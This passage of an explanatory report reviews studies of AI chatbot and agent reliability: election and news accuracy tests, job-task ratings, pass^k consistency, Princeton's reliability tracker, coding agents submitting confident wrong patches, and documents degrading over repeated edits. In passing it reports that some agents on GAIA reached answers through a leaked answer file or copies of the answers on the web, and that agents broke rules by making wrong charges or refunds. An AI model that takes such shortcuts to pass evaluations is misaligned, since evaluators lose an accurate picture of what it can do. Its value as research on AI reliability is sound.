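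Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported in May on a newer test, in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on a wide range of news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, a commentary on the test, cites error rates of 26% for "evergreen" questions and 44% for breaking news. The higher rate for breaking news is consistent with many errors coming from missing or outdated information.

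### Voting

The most recent results, from October 2026, come from a test of seven chatbots and AI search products that the consultancy Dewey Square Group ran for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The American broadcaster NPR reported on the test in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). On questions about the logistics of voting, 13.9% of answers were inaccurate or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026).

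The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because the testers used its developer interface for part of the work. The nonprofit said it had compared that interface with the web version and found similar results.

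In June 2026, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states, with web search switched on (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). They wrote full reference answers from official sources, used a language model to flag possible problems, and then had seven analysts code the replies. They found that 71% of the 900 English replies were accurate and complete.

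| Model | Accurate and complete in English |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% |

Some failures were basic. Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day, and 20% of DeepSeek's replies relied on information from past elections. In Spanish, only 55% of all replies were accurate and complete. Each model answered each question once, so the test can't distinguish questions a model always gets wrong from those it occasionally gets wrong.

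Models have probably improved at this task. In an early 2024 test that PBS reported, workshop participants rated more than half the answers from five models as inaccurate. But that test used different questions and raters, so comparing its results with current ones doesn't measure the improvement.

### Job tasks and legal work

The broadest test of everyday work is in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT's FutureTech research group. They started from a US government list of the tasks in each occupation, used GPT-4 to select those where a language model might save at least 10% of the time, and wrote realistic examples of each. They tested more than 40 models, giving each example to five of them. People with experience of the job then rated the results from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would see them. A 7 means the work is "minimally sufficient"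 without edits, an 8 means it is of average quality, and a 9 means it is superior.

By March 2026, Mertens and colleagues had more than 17,000 ratings covering over 3,000 tasks. About 60% of the outputs were rated 7 or higher, but that figure includes both strong models and small and old ones, such as Llama 2. For the leading models of the third quarter of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimated success rate ranged from about 79% on tasks that take a person five minutes to 60% on tasks that take 24 hours. In a July update based on more than 60,000 ratings, they estimated that models from the same period had a success rate of over 70% on tasks that take about an hour and a half. Neither version covers the models of late 2026.

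Success also varied by occupation, with rates of 63% for office and administrative work, 56% for computing and mathematics, and 53% for management. Legal work had the lowest rate of the 22 groups, at 47%, but that figure is based on 250 ratings, so chance could move it by six points or more either way.

An output that this study counts as a failure can still be useful. Ratings of 4 to 6 count as failures and mean that the output needs major, moderate or minor edits, so a good draft with one awkward paragraph may fail. An output with an error can also count as a success if the rater overlooks the error. The ratings measure whether work looks acceptable to an experienced person, and such work may still contain wrong figures.

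The legal figure also doesn't measure how often models invent citations, the best-known failure in that field. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 after submitting invented cases they had believed were real. That incident shows that a false citation can get past professionals, but estimating the rate would require counting all the citations models produce, including the correct ones.

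### One set of answers, several failure rates

These percentages aren't directly comparable. A failure rate depends heavily on what the testers count as a failure, so the same answers can produce very different rates. The EBU and BBC rows below include figures from Pew Research Center and MediaPost, and the job-task rows are calculated from the curves that Mertens and colleagues fitted to their March data.

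| Answers | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| News, EBU and BBC | Any problem | 81% |
| | At least one significant issue | 45% |
| | Invented details or outdated information | 20% |
| Voting, June 2026, English | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% |
| | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| Voting, October 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
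| One-hour job tasks, all models | Below average quality without edits | 48% |
| | Below minimally sufficient without edits | 37% |

It is hard to separate trivial errors from serious ones. De la Fuente and colleagues say that 12% of the English replies in their test could meaningfully mislead voters. That figure excludes incomplete replies, which their coding rules define as ones that could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. With those included, 29% of the replies could do harm.

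The choice of questions also affects the measured error rate. De la Fuente and colleagues picked states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies, and they warn against treating their results as national estimates. They tested the models available for free, but reached five of the six through developer interfaces, which may lack the instructions and safeguards in the consumer apps. By contrast, Mertens and colleagues included only tasks where a language model seemed likely to help, and supplied all the information needed. They note that collecting this information can be difficult or expensive in real work.

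A model's result on one test may be a poor predictor of its result on another. Gemini did worst in the EBU and BBC study but came second of six in the June voting test. The version of Gemini, the questions and the definition of failure had all changed, so the two results don't show how much the model itself improved.

An average across the tests would be no better, because it would apply only to a person who splits their requests equally between news, voting and office work and uses a mixture of models from 2024 to 2026.

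### Programs and people as the alternative

The claim being tested is that language models fail more often than conventional tools on the same tasks. This is plainly true of a model working alone to count letters or retrieve a stored date. The comparison is less direct for voting questions, because a state's election website holds the current rules but the voter has to find the right page and work out which rule applies. A chatbot could at least help voters find the page, but the States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT and Google's AI sent voters to the official site less than half the time.

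In legal research, searching a database of cases can show whether a cited case exists, but someone has to read the case to decide whether it supports the argument.

Search engines can be less reliable than chatbots for news. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reported on a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The test used 30 questions, six chatbots and four search engines, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than the search engines to repeat them uncritically, although AI summaries above search results did worse. Search engines are at a disadvantage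 on such questions because they look for pages that match the query, which includes the falsehood. The result may not apply to questions without a false premise, but it is a counterexample to the general claim that language models are less reliable than conventional software.

Most of the job tasks, such as replying to an unhappy client or planning a training session, have no conventional tool, so the fair comparison is with a person, who also makes mistakes. If Panko's 2% to 5% for complex mental work is the error rate for each step of a task, and the errors are independent, a person doing a twenty-step task has a 33% to 64% chance of making at least one mistake before any review. A model that produces fully correct work 70% of the time might then be no worse than a person whose work hasn't been reviewed.

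The ratings that Mertens and colleagues collected give some support to this objection. On the fitted curve, 52% of outputs for one-hour tasks are of average quality or better without edits. If "average" means the middle of the range of human work, about half of what people produce falls below it too, so the tested models would be roughly level with the workers. But raters may well have used "average" to mean the ordinary competent work that most employees deliver most of the time, in which case the models were clearly behind. The raters judged only the models' work, so the study doesn't show which reading is right. To find out, experienced workers would have to complete the same tasks, and raters would have to judge both sets of results without knowing which came from a model.

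## Consistent success and warning of failure

These failure rates are all averages over many tasks. A user can't tell from them whether a model that does a job correctly this month will do it correctly next month, or whether its wrong answers will come with any warning.

### Two agents that score 80%

Suppose an office tests two agents on ten monthly jobs, and both succeed 80% of the time. Agent A always gets the same eight jobs right and the same two wrong. Agent B has an 80% chance of getting each job right, independently each month.

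Researchers tell such agents apart with two measures. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent's chance of success on a task is p, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and its pass^k is pᵏ. Researchers average each measure over all tasks.

| | Average success rate | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
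| Agent B | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Agent A is like the expenses tool that fails only on foreign currency. Once somebody has found the two jobs it gets wrong, the office can give it the other eight. The office would have to check agent B's work on every job, because over five months it would get only about three of the ten right every time, and nobody could name those three in advance. But agent B is more useful than agent A when the office can quickly test whether an answer is right, because it can rerun agent B until it succeeds.

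Programmers often have such tests, so pass@k became a common measure for code. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for work like customer service, where every customer needs the right result. The paper's benchmark, also called τ-bench, has agents serve simulated shoppers and airline passengers.

Testers can estimate both measures from a limited number of runs by looking at every possible group of k runs. If an agent succeeds on four runs out of five, the five runs form ten pairs. Six pairs consist of two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. All ten contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1.

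Real agents fall between A and B. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites τ-bench results in which GPT-4o, an older model, succeeded on 61% of single attempts at shopping tasks but had a pass^8 of only 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have been dependable on some tasks and erratic on others.

Newer models are also consistent on some tasks and inconsistent on others. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-analysis work, labels its tasks "go", "divert" or "stop". GLM-5.3-Flash attempted each of 48 "go" tasks three times and solved 54% at least once (pass@3) but only 31% every time (pass^3). GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 and pass^3 were equal on the "stop" tasks, so it either solved a task in all three attempts or failed all three. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of the 13 agents did not solve any task in all three attempts.

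pass^k is still an average over tasks, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out. An update could repair one of agent A's failing jobs and break one of the eight good ones, and pass^5 would stay at 0.80. The paper therefore compares repeated runs of each task before and after a change. The office would have to do something similar whenever its agent changed.

### The Princeton study

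Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University set out to measure four dimensions of reliability, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failures, and safety, by which they mean limits on the damage when something goes wrong. Their February 2026 preprint covered 14 models. The final version, published later that year at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026.

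The Princeton group used two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline tasks from τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps towards a short answer. In the airline tasks, an agent talks to a simulated passenger and changes or cancels bookings. An attempt succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used the remaining 26.

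Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero for models that supported it, so the variation in those models' results came from causes such as rounding and server load. In further runs, they reworded the instructions, made software tools fail, and changed date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and they used GPT-4o to check the transcripts for broken rules.

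The table gives the scores from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* as of late November 2026, averaged over the two benchmarks. GPT-5.5, released in April, is one of the newest models included.

| Dimension | Metric | What a score of 1 means | Range for 15 agents | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Each task always succeeds or always fails | 0.55–0.87 | 0.71 |
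| | Types of action | Every run uses the same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 | 0.79 |
| | Order of actions | Every run takes them in the same order | 0.58–0.78 | 0.67 |
| | Resources | Every run costs the same | 0.68–0.81 | 0.72 |
| Robustness | Faults | Failing tools cause no loss of accuracy | 0.81–1.00 | 1.00 |
| | Formats | Changed data formats cause no loss | 0.82–1.00 | 0.94 |
| | Rewording | Reworded instructions cause no loss | 0.76–0.96 | 0.95 |
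| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 | 0.89 |
| | Discrimination | Every success has a higher confidence than every failure | 0.54–0.75 | 0.74 |
| | Brier score | Full confidence in every success, none in any failure | 0.43–0.84 | 0.82 |
| Safety | Compliance | No task breaks a rule | 0.67–0.99 | 0.96 |
| | Harm | Broken rules are never serious | 0.39–0.88 | 0.45 |

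Over the two years, accuracy rose much faster than the overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. GPT-5.5's overall consistency is 0.84 on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model. The booking system in τ-bench permits a limited set of actions, while a search of the open web in GAIA can start almost anywhere.

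Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more between runs.

The scores for handling faults are high partly because the test was easy. The test program picked 20% of tool calls to fail, but the published pseudocode then allows up to three automatic retries, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. If the test ran that way, only about 2% of calls ended in a failure that the agent had to handle (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

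On safety, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide catastrophic damage that an agent does in 1% of cases. The harm metric covers only tasks in which the agent broke a rule, so for the best agents it is probably based on only a few cases.

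### How the consistency score works

If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs of a task, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. The outcome-consistency score is 1 minus the variance as a share of that maximum:

consistency = 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

The first version of the formula was wrong. It divided the variance estimate by the largest variance possible at the observed success rate, rather than by 0.25. The estimate also included a standard small-sample correction, which multiplies the variance by K/(K − 1) for K runs. With five runs, every task with mixed results therefore had a ratio of 1.25 and a score of −0.25, which the program replaced with zero.

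| Successes in five runs | First formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0 | 0.04 |

Four outside readers spotted the mistake. The first formula had accidentally measured the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. That number is easy to understand, but the preprint's scores can't be compared with the current ones, so a rise between the two versions is not evidence of progress.

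If an agent's corrected score is s, two runs of the same task have about a (1 + s)/2 chance of ending the same way. For GPT-5.5, which scores 0.71, that is about 85%. Running each task only five times makes an erratic agent look somewhat steadier than it is, because a few runs can agree by luck. Agent B, which solves every task 80% of the time, has a true score of 0.36 but would average 0.49 in five-run tests.

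An agent can score well on consistency by repeatedly failing the same tasks. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists the same outcome consistency, 0.84, for an agent that solved 79.2% of the tasks and one that solved 12.9%. Outcome consistency is therefore of little use for choosing an agent without accuracy, and pass^k combines the two.

The Princeton group also closed three routes by which agents could reach the answers to GAIA's questions. A file in a folder the agent could open contained the correct answer, the names of other folders revealed which benchmark the agent was taking, and some agents went straight to websites that host copies of the answers. Another repair added a missing software component, without which agents had failed every task that involved an Excel file. Older GAIA scores from this test program may therefore be too high on some tasks and too low on others.

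### Reworded requests

GPT-4o wrote five reworded versions of each task's instructions, which had to imitate the way people type while keeping all the information. For example, a question about the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower became "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)". The rewording score is the accuracy on these versions divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1.

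On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy when tasks were reworded. On GAIA, the rewording scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. The agent with the best overall reliability on GAIA scored 0.77, solving 68.5% of the original tasks but only about 53% of the reworded ones. Another agent, with an accuracy of 73.3%, lost only 4% of that accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues think that a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead an agent to run a different web search, and that later steps then compound the misunderstanding. τ-bench leaves less room for this because few actions are valid at any point.

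Some of the loss may come from the rewordings. One version of the Eiffel Tower question mentions France and asks directly for the population of Paris, so the agent has less to work out. A version that garbled a detail would make the task harder. The study does not describe any human check that the versions were equivalent.

Given these results, the office with ten monthly jobs has a reason to save the wording of each request along with the list of jobs that work, because a job that worked with one wording may fail when a colleague asks for it in different words.

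### Ten answers and their confidence scores

An agent that fails unpredictably could still save work if its stated confidence showed which answers to check. Confidence scores can be judged separately on calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate, and discrimination, which is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

The three imaginary agents in this table each give ten answers, of which eight are right.

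| Agent | Confidence in the eight right answers | Confidence in the two wrong answers | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 80% for all | 80% for both | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Overconfident | 99% for all | 95% for both | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Mixed | 90% for six, 50% for two | 90% for one, 50% for one | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.84 |

To score calibration, a tester groups the answers by stated confidence and finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The score is 1 minus the average gap, weighted by group size. The uniform agent scores 1, since its stated confidence is 80% and 80% of its answers are right. The overconfident agent's stated confidence is about 98%, which gives a gap of about 18 points if all its answers fall in one group.

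To score discrimination, the tester pairs each right answer with each wrong one, making 16 pairs here, and calculates the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence. Ties count as half. Statisticians call this share the AUROC, and random confidence scores would average 0.5.

Suppose the user decides to check only the low-confidence answers. The uniform agent is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the user choose which answers to check. The overconfident agent's percentages are badly wrong, yet a user who had learned to check everything below 97% would catch both errors without checking any right answers. With the mixed agent, the user would check the three answers at 50% and catch one error. One of the seven unchecked answers would still be wrong, a failure rate of 14%, compared with 20% for all ten.

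The Brier score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. These agents have nearly the same Brier score, although their warnings range from useless to perfect. Rabanser and colleagues use only this score to measure overall predictability, so the discrimination column is a better guide for users who want to know where to check.

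The Brier scores also allow a comparison with the uniform agent. An agent with success rate p that always stated p as its confidence would have a Brier score of 1 − p(1 − p). Only two of the 15 agents clearly beat that score on GAIA, including GPT-5.5. The comparison is demanding for a new kind of task, because the agent would have to know its success rate in advance. But a user with a record of past results could get the same number from that record, without asking the agent.

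### When warnings fail

Calibration has improved markedly in recent models, especially Claude models, but discrimination has lagged. On GAIA, discrimination hasn't noticeably improved, and some of the newest models do worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on GAIA has the lowest discrimination of the 15 agents, at 0.57, despite a calibration of 0.79.

On τ-bench, the trend is better but the scores are low. Princeton University rates GPT-5.2 there at 0.73 for calibration and 0.57 for discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues also tested keeping only the answers with the highest confidence. For most models on τ-bench, this raised accuracy no more than discarding answers at random did. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models showed some ability to pick out their better answers.

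With discrimination that weak, a rule of checking only low-confidence answers saves time mainly by letting errors through at nearly the usual rate. It may still be worthwhile for rough work, or for a model and task where the user has tested the scores. (People also miss errors in the answers they do check.)

These findings concern the confidence an agent reports when asked. Other ways to estimate the chance of success include having a second model read the transcript, training a predictor on past successes and failures, and using the agent's internal probabilities. Rabanser and colleagues chose self-reported confidence because ordinary users of commercial models can't see those probabilities and rarely have the data to train a predictor. The study shows that the most accessible warning is weak, but it doesn't rule out a better one.

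Users could also run the same task several times and treat disagreement as a warning. This would catch many of agent B's errors but none of agent A's.

### The same wrong repair five times

Mehta, a researcher at the data company Snowflake, found in *Confident and Wrong* (2026) that coding agents often behave like agent A. Mehta took 50 reports of real bugs in five Python projects and had four models attempt each one five times. An agent finished by submitting a patch, a proposed change to the code, and the project's own tests showed whether it worked.

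| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs whose patch passed | Bugs with five patches, all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

Mehta calls the cases in the last column silent semantic failures. In these cases, the agent finishes normally every time and submits what looks like a repair, but no patch works. They account for 68% of GPT-5's failed runs and 80% of Llama 4's. On most bugs, either all five patches passed or none did, so repeated runs usually agreed whether or not they were right.

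One bug was that the software silently converted a certain kind of data table, and the fix was to remove the conversion. In all five runs, Claude misread the bug report as a request to add a warning message and keep the conversion, taking 30 to 50 steps each time. GPT-5 made the same mistake in only seven steps.

Wrong patches for the same bug were much more similar to one another than patches for different bugs were. This alone proves little, because any two attempts at one bug are likely to change the same code. But the wrong patches were also more alike than those in cases where the agent submitted a patch on only some runs and never succeeded, which supports Mehta's view that the agents settle on one misreading.

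Asking a different model would help with only some of these errors. Seven bugs produced silent failures in at least three of the four models, while 16 did so in only one.

Gemini submitted the fewest patches, but 71% of them passed, slightly more than Claude's 67%. It didn't necessarily recognise which bugs were too hard. On one bug, it repeated the same search commands on every run until it reached its 250-step limit. A missing patch is still a clear warning, like a script stopping with an error message.

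Mehta also gave the agents old reports of bugs that had already been fixed, so the right response was to change nothing. Every model edited the correct code on at least 60% of its runs. Telling agents to explain the bug before editing, or to write a failing test first, barely changed the share of patches that passed. GPT-5's pass rate was 44.4% with neither instruction, 46.0% when told to explain the bug, and 44.0% when told to write a failing test.

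The study also shows how little "consistent" means until someone specifies what should stay the same. Mehta measured how much the number of steps varied between runs, how similar the commands were, and how similar the patches were. Across the 200 combinations of model and bug, variation in the number of steps had a correlation of only 0.14 with differences in the commands, and a slightly negative one with differences in the patches. Claude had the steadiest number of steps and the least similar patches. (The paper's text describes Claude's patches as the most consistent, but its own table shows the opposite.)

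Running the projects' tests would have caught these failures, so only someone who checked just whether the agent finished would miss them. Many everyday tasks have no such tests. The experiment covers one programming language, one simple agent program and models that their makers have since replaced, so the exact rates may be quite different now. Still, the 19 bugs that GPT-5 got wrong in all five runs are a serious counterexample for users who treat agreement between runs as evidence of correctness.

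### Objections to the scores

Two benchmarks are a small sample of the work people give to agents. With only 26 airline tasks, each task counts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one agent program per benchmark, and they note that running agents at a temperature of zero may make them look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. When they dropped the 24 faulty airline tasks, calibration improved for almost every agent, because an agent that is confident in a right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

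The equal weights are harder to defend for an individual user. Consistency and robustness each make up a third of the overall reliability score. Outcome consistency is only a third of the consistency score, so whether an agent succeeds every time determines just a ninth of the total. Almost every agent scores highly on robustness. The least accurate agent averages 16.7% accuracy over the two benchmarks but gets 0.92 for robustness and 0.69 overall.

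High starting scores also leave less room for improvement, which may account for part of the slow trend. Between the agents with the lowest and highest reliability scores, the failure rate falls from 83% to 25%, while the distance from a perfect reliability score falls from 0.31 to 0.13. Reliability does improve on this comparison, though still less than accuracy. In *New Paper*, their article about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their choice of metrics is partly subjective, although they settled the list before running the experiments. They also say they don't expect agents to reach full reliability in three years, as a straight-line projection would imply, because they think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before.

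Another objection is that varied solutions can all be right. In Mehta's study, Claude's patches were the least alike, yet it repaired the bug on a larger share of its runs than any other model. The objection is a fair criticism of the metrics for actions and their order, which Rabanser and colleagues say users can leave out. Someone who wants party ideas would not want the same list every time, though an auditor may need every refund to follow the same steps. The objection doesn't apply to outcome consistency or pass^k, which depend only on whether each attempt succeeded, so five different patches that all work would get full marks.

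The difference between agents A and B shrinks as accuracy rises. With an average success rate of 80%, pass^5 can be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.80, depending on how the failures are spread over the tasks. At 99%, it is between 0.95 and 0.99. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that agents working alone on high-stakes tasks would need 99.9% to 99.999% before unpredictable failures stopped mattering. A person adding up travel expenses could accept less, though. No agent in the tracker averages more than 80% on the two benchmarks, but the tracker doesn't yet include the stronger models released since May 2026.

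## How errors accumulate over many steps

Adding up figures from forty emails requires reading all forty correctly, because one wrong reading usually makes the total wrong. If a model reads each email correctly 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all forty right only 67% of the time. The same calculation applies to agents on longer jobs, where each step often starts from the result of the previous one.

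### The arithmetic of long jobs

If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all succeed is pⁿ. The formula for pass^k looks the same, but here n counts the steps in one job, not repeated attempts at it.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
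| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, that they fail independently, and that nobody repairs mistakes. Real jobs break all three assumptions, which sometimes makes success more likely than the formula predicts.

For a given average success rate per step, a job is slightly less likely to succeed if some of its steps are harder than others. If a hundred steps succeed 99% of the time on average, but one of them succeeds only half the time, the chance of a run without errors is about 30%, compared with 37% when all the steps are equally hard. When some jobs are harder than others, more jobs succeed overall. Suppose half of all jobs consist of steps that never fail and the other half of steps that succeed 98% of the time. The average step still succeeds 99% of the time, but 57% of hundred-step jobs now finish without an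 error, because the failures are concentrated in the harder half.

When an early mistake causes later ones, the damage grows, but the chance of a flawless job stays the same because the first mistake has already ruined it. The agent's ability to recover matters more. If it catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the success rate of each step effectively rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the chance of getting a hundred steps right rises from 37% to 90%.

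### Twenty edits to one document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how errors build up when a model repeatedly edits the same document. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation.

Scoring an edited document normally requires a correct version to compare it with. Laban and colleagues at Microsoft Research avoided this by using edits that can be undone. In one example, the model splits a non-profit's accounting ledger into files by type of expense. In a fresh session, it then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. The researchers tested 19 models on ten such round trips in a row, or twenty edits per model.

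Each domain has its own scoring program, which compares the meaning of two documents rather than their wording. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score a lot. A score of 100% means the content is intact.

The table compares some of the final scores with predictions from a version of the simple model in which every round trip preserves the same share of the score as the first.

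| Model | After one round trip | After ten, predicted | After ten, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | under 1% | 14.7% |

The best three models lost about 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50%. Every language model in the table did better than the simple model predicts, but by very different margins. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored nearly the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten, so a short trial would not have shown which was safer for long tasks.

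Averaging over easy and hard documents explains only part of the discrepancy. If three-quarters of the documents survived every round trip intact and the rest lost 12.8% each time, the average would be 96.8% after one round trip and 81% after ten, almost exactly matching Gemini's results. But the average after six would be 86%, while Gemini scored 83.9%, much closer to the simple model's 82%. Gemini's scores kept falling at nearly the original rate for six round trips and then levelled off.

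The levelling-off probably has to do with the supply of edits. Each set of documents came with only five to ten of them, so most runs started repeating edits before the end. An edit that has already garbled the vulnerable part of a document may find little left to garble. Laban and colleagues did find that repeating a single edit throughout causes less damage than rotating several. Even so, repetition did not stop the decline. When they extended the test to a hundred edits, GPT 5.4 fell to 58.7%. (The simple model predicts 5%.)

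### Rare, large errors

In individual runs, a model would return a document almost intact for several round trips and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in one, although the averages suggest a gradual decline. Laban and colleagues call a loss of at least 10 points a critical failure, and these account for about 80% of all the damage. Stronger models had them later and less often. Gemini had at least one in 38% of its runs, and GPT 5.4 in 55%.

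This pattern makes spot checks less informative for users, because a document that is still correct after four edits may be damaged by the fifth. Weak models mostly deleted content, which someone may notice because the document gets shorter. In the leading models, most of the damage was content that was still there but wrong.

Laban and colleagues count a model as ready for a domain if it scores at least 98% after twenty edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 19 models tested, was ready in 11 of the 52 domains. Python code was the only domain in which most models were ready (17 of 19). Models generally did better on code and other highly structured text than on prose, and edits that reorganised a whole document did more harm than local changes.

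Errors also accumulated faster in longer documents. GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4% with documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% with 10,000 tokens, although the two scores were only seven points apart after one round trip. The main test also gave the models related documents that they didn't need for the edits. Removing these raised GPT 5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%, so a user can prevent some of the damage by supplying only the relevant files.

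### Tools did not help

In the main test, models had to write out every document in full, which gave them a chance to alter any line. An agent with software tools could change only the relevant lines, or write a short program to do it. Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, but all four performed worse with them.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
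|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5% | 68.3% |
| GPT 5.2 | 66.1% | 63.4% |
| GPT 5.1 | 60.5% | 52.1% |
| GPT 4.1 | 49.5% | 40.4% |

The agents used two to five times as much input text as the models without tools, and long inputs tend to make models less accurate. The agents also often rewrote files directly instead of editing them with code. GPT 4.1 used code for 10% of its edits and GPT 5.4 for 45%. GPT 5.4's extra losses all came in the first round trip, when it scored five points lower with tools than without. By the tenth round trip, the gap had narrowed to three points.

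This result has limited scope because Laban and colleagues used an agent program they describe as basic. They also left out edits that a short script could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet, so the experiment doesn't test the cases where replacing a step with program code would help most.

One can also object that a sensible user would keep the original ledger instead of asking a model to reconstruct it, and would check the document at some point during twenty edits. With saved versions, a user who notices a critical failure right away loses only one edit. On the other hand, the benchmark misses some mistakes that a round trip undoes. If the model puts a taxi fare in the file for hotel bills, merging the files restores a perfect ledger and the benchmark records no error, but a user who wanted the separate files would have a wrong hotel total.

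The results will also become outdated quickly. GPT-4o and GPT 5.4, released 16 months apart, scored 14.7% and 71.5%, and GPT 5.4 was released in March 2026. Newer models may well be ready in many more domains. If a conventional script could split a ledger and merge it back unchanged once, it would return the same ledger after ten round trips or ten thousand.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

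DELEGATE-52 counts edits, but most jobs don't divide into countable steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%. Both horizons are measured in the human expert's time, and the agent is usually several times faster.

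To get these figures, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each agent six times per task and fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

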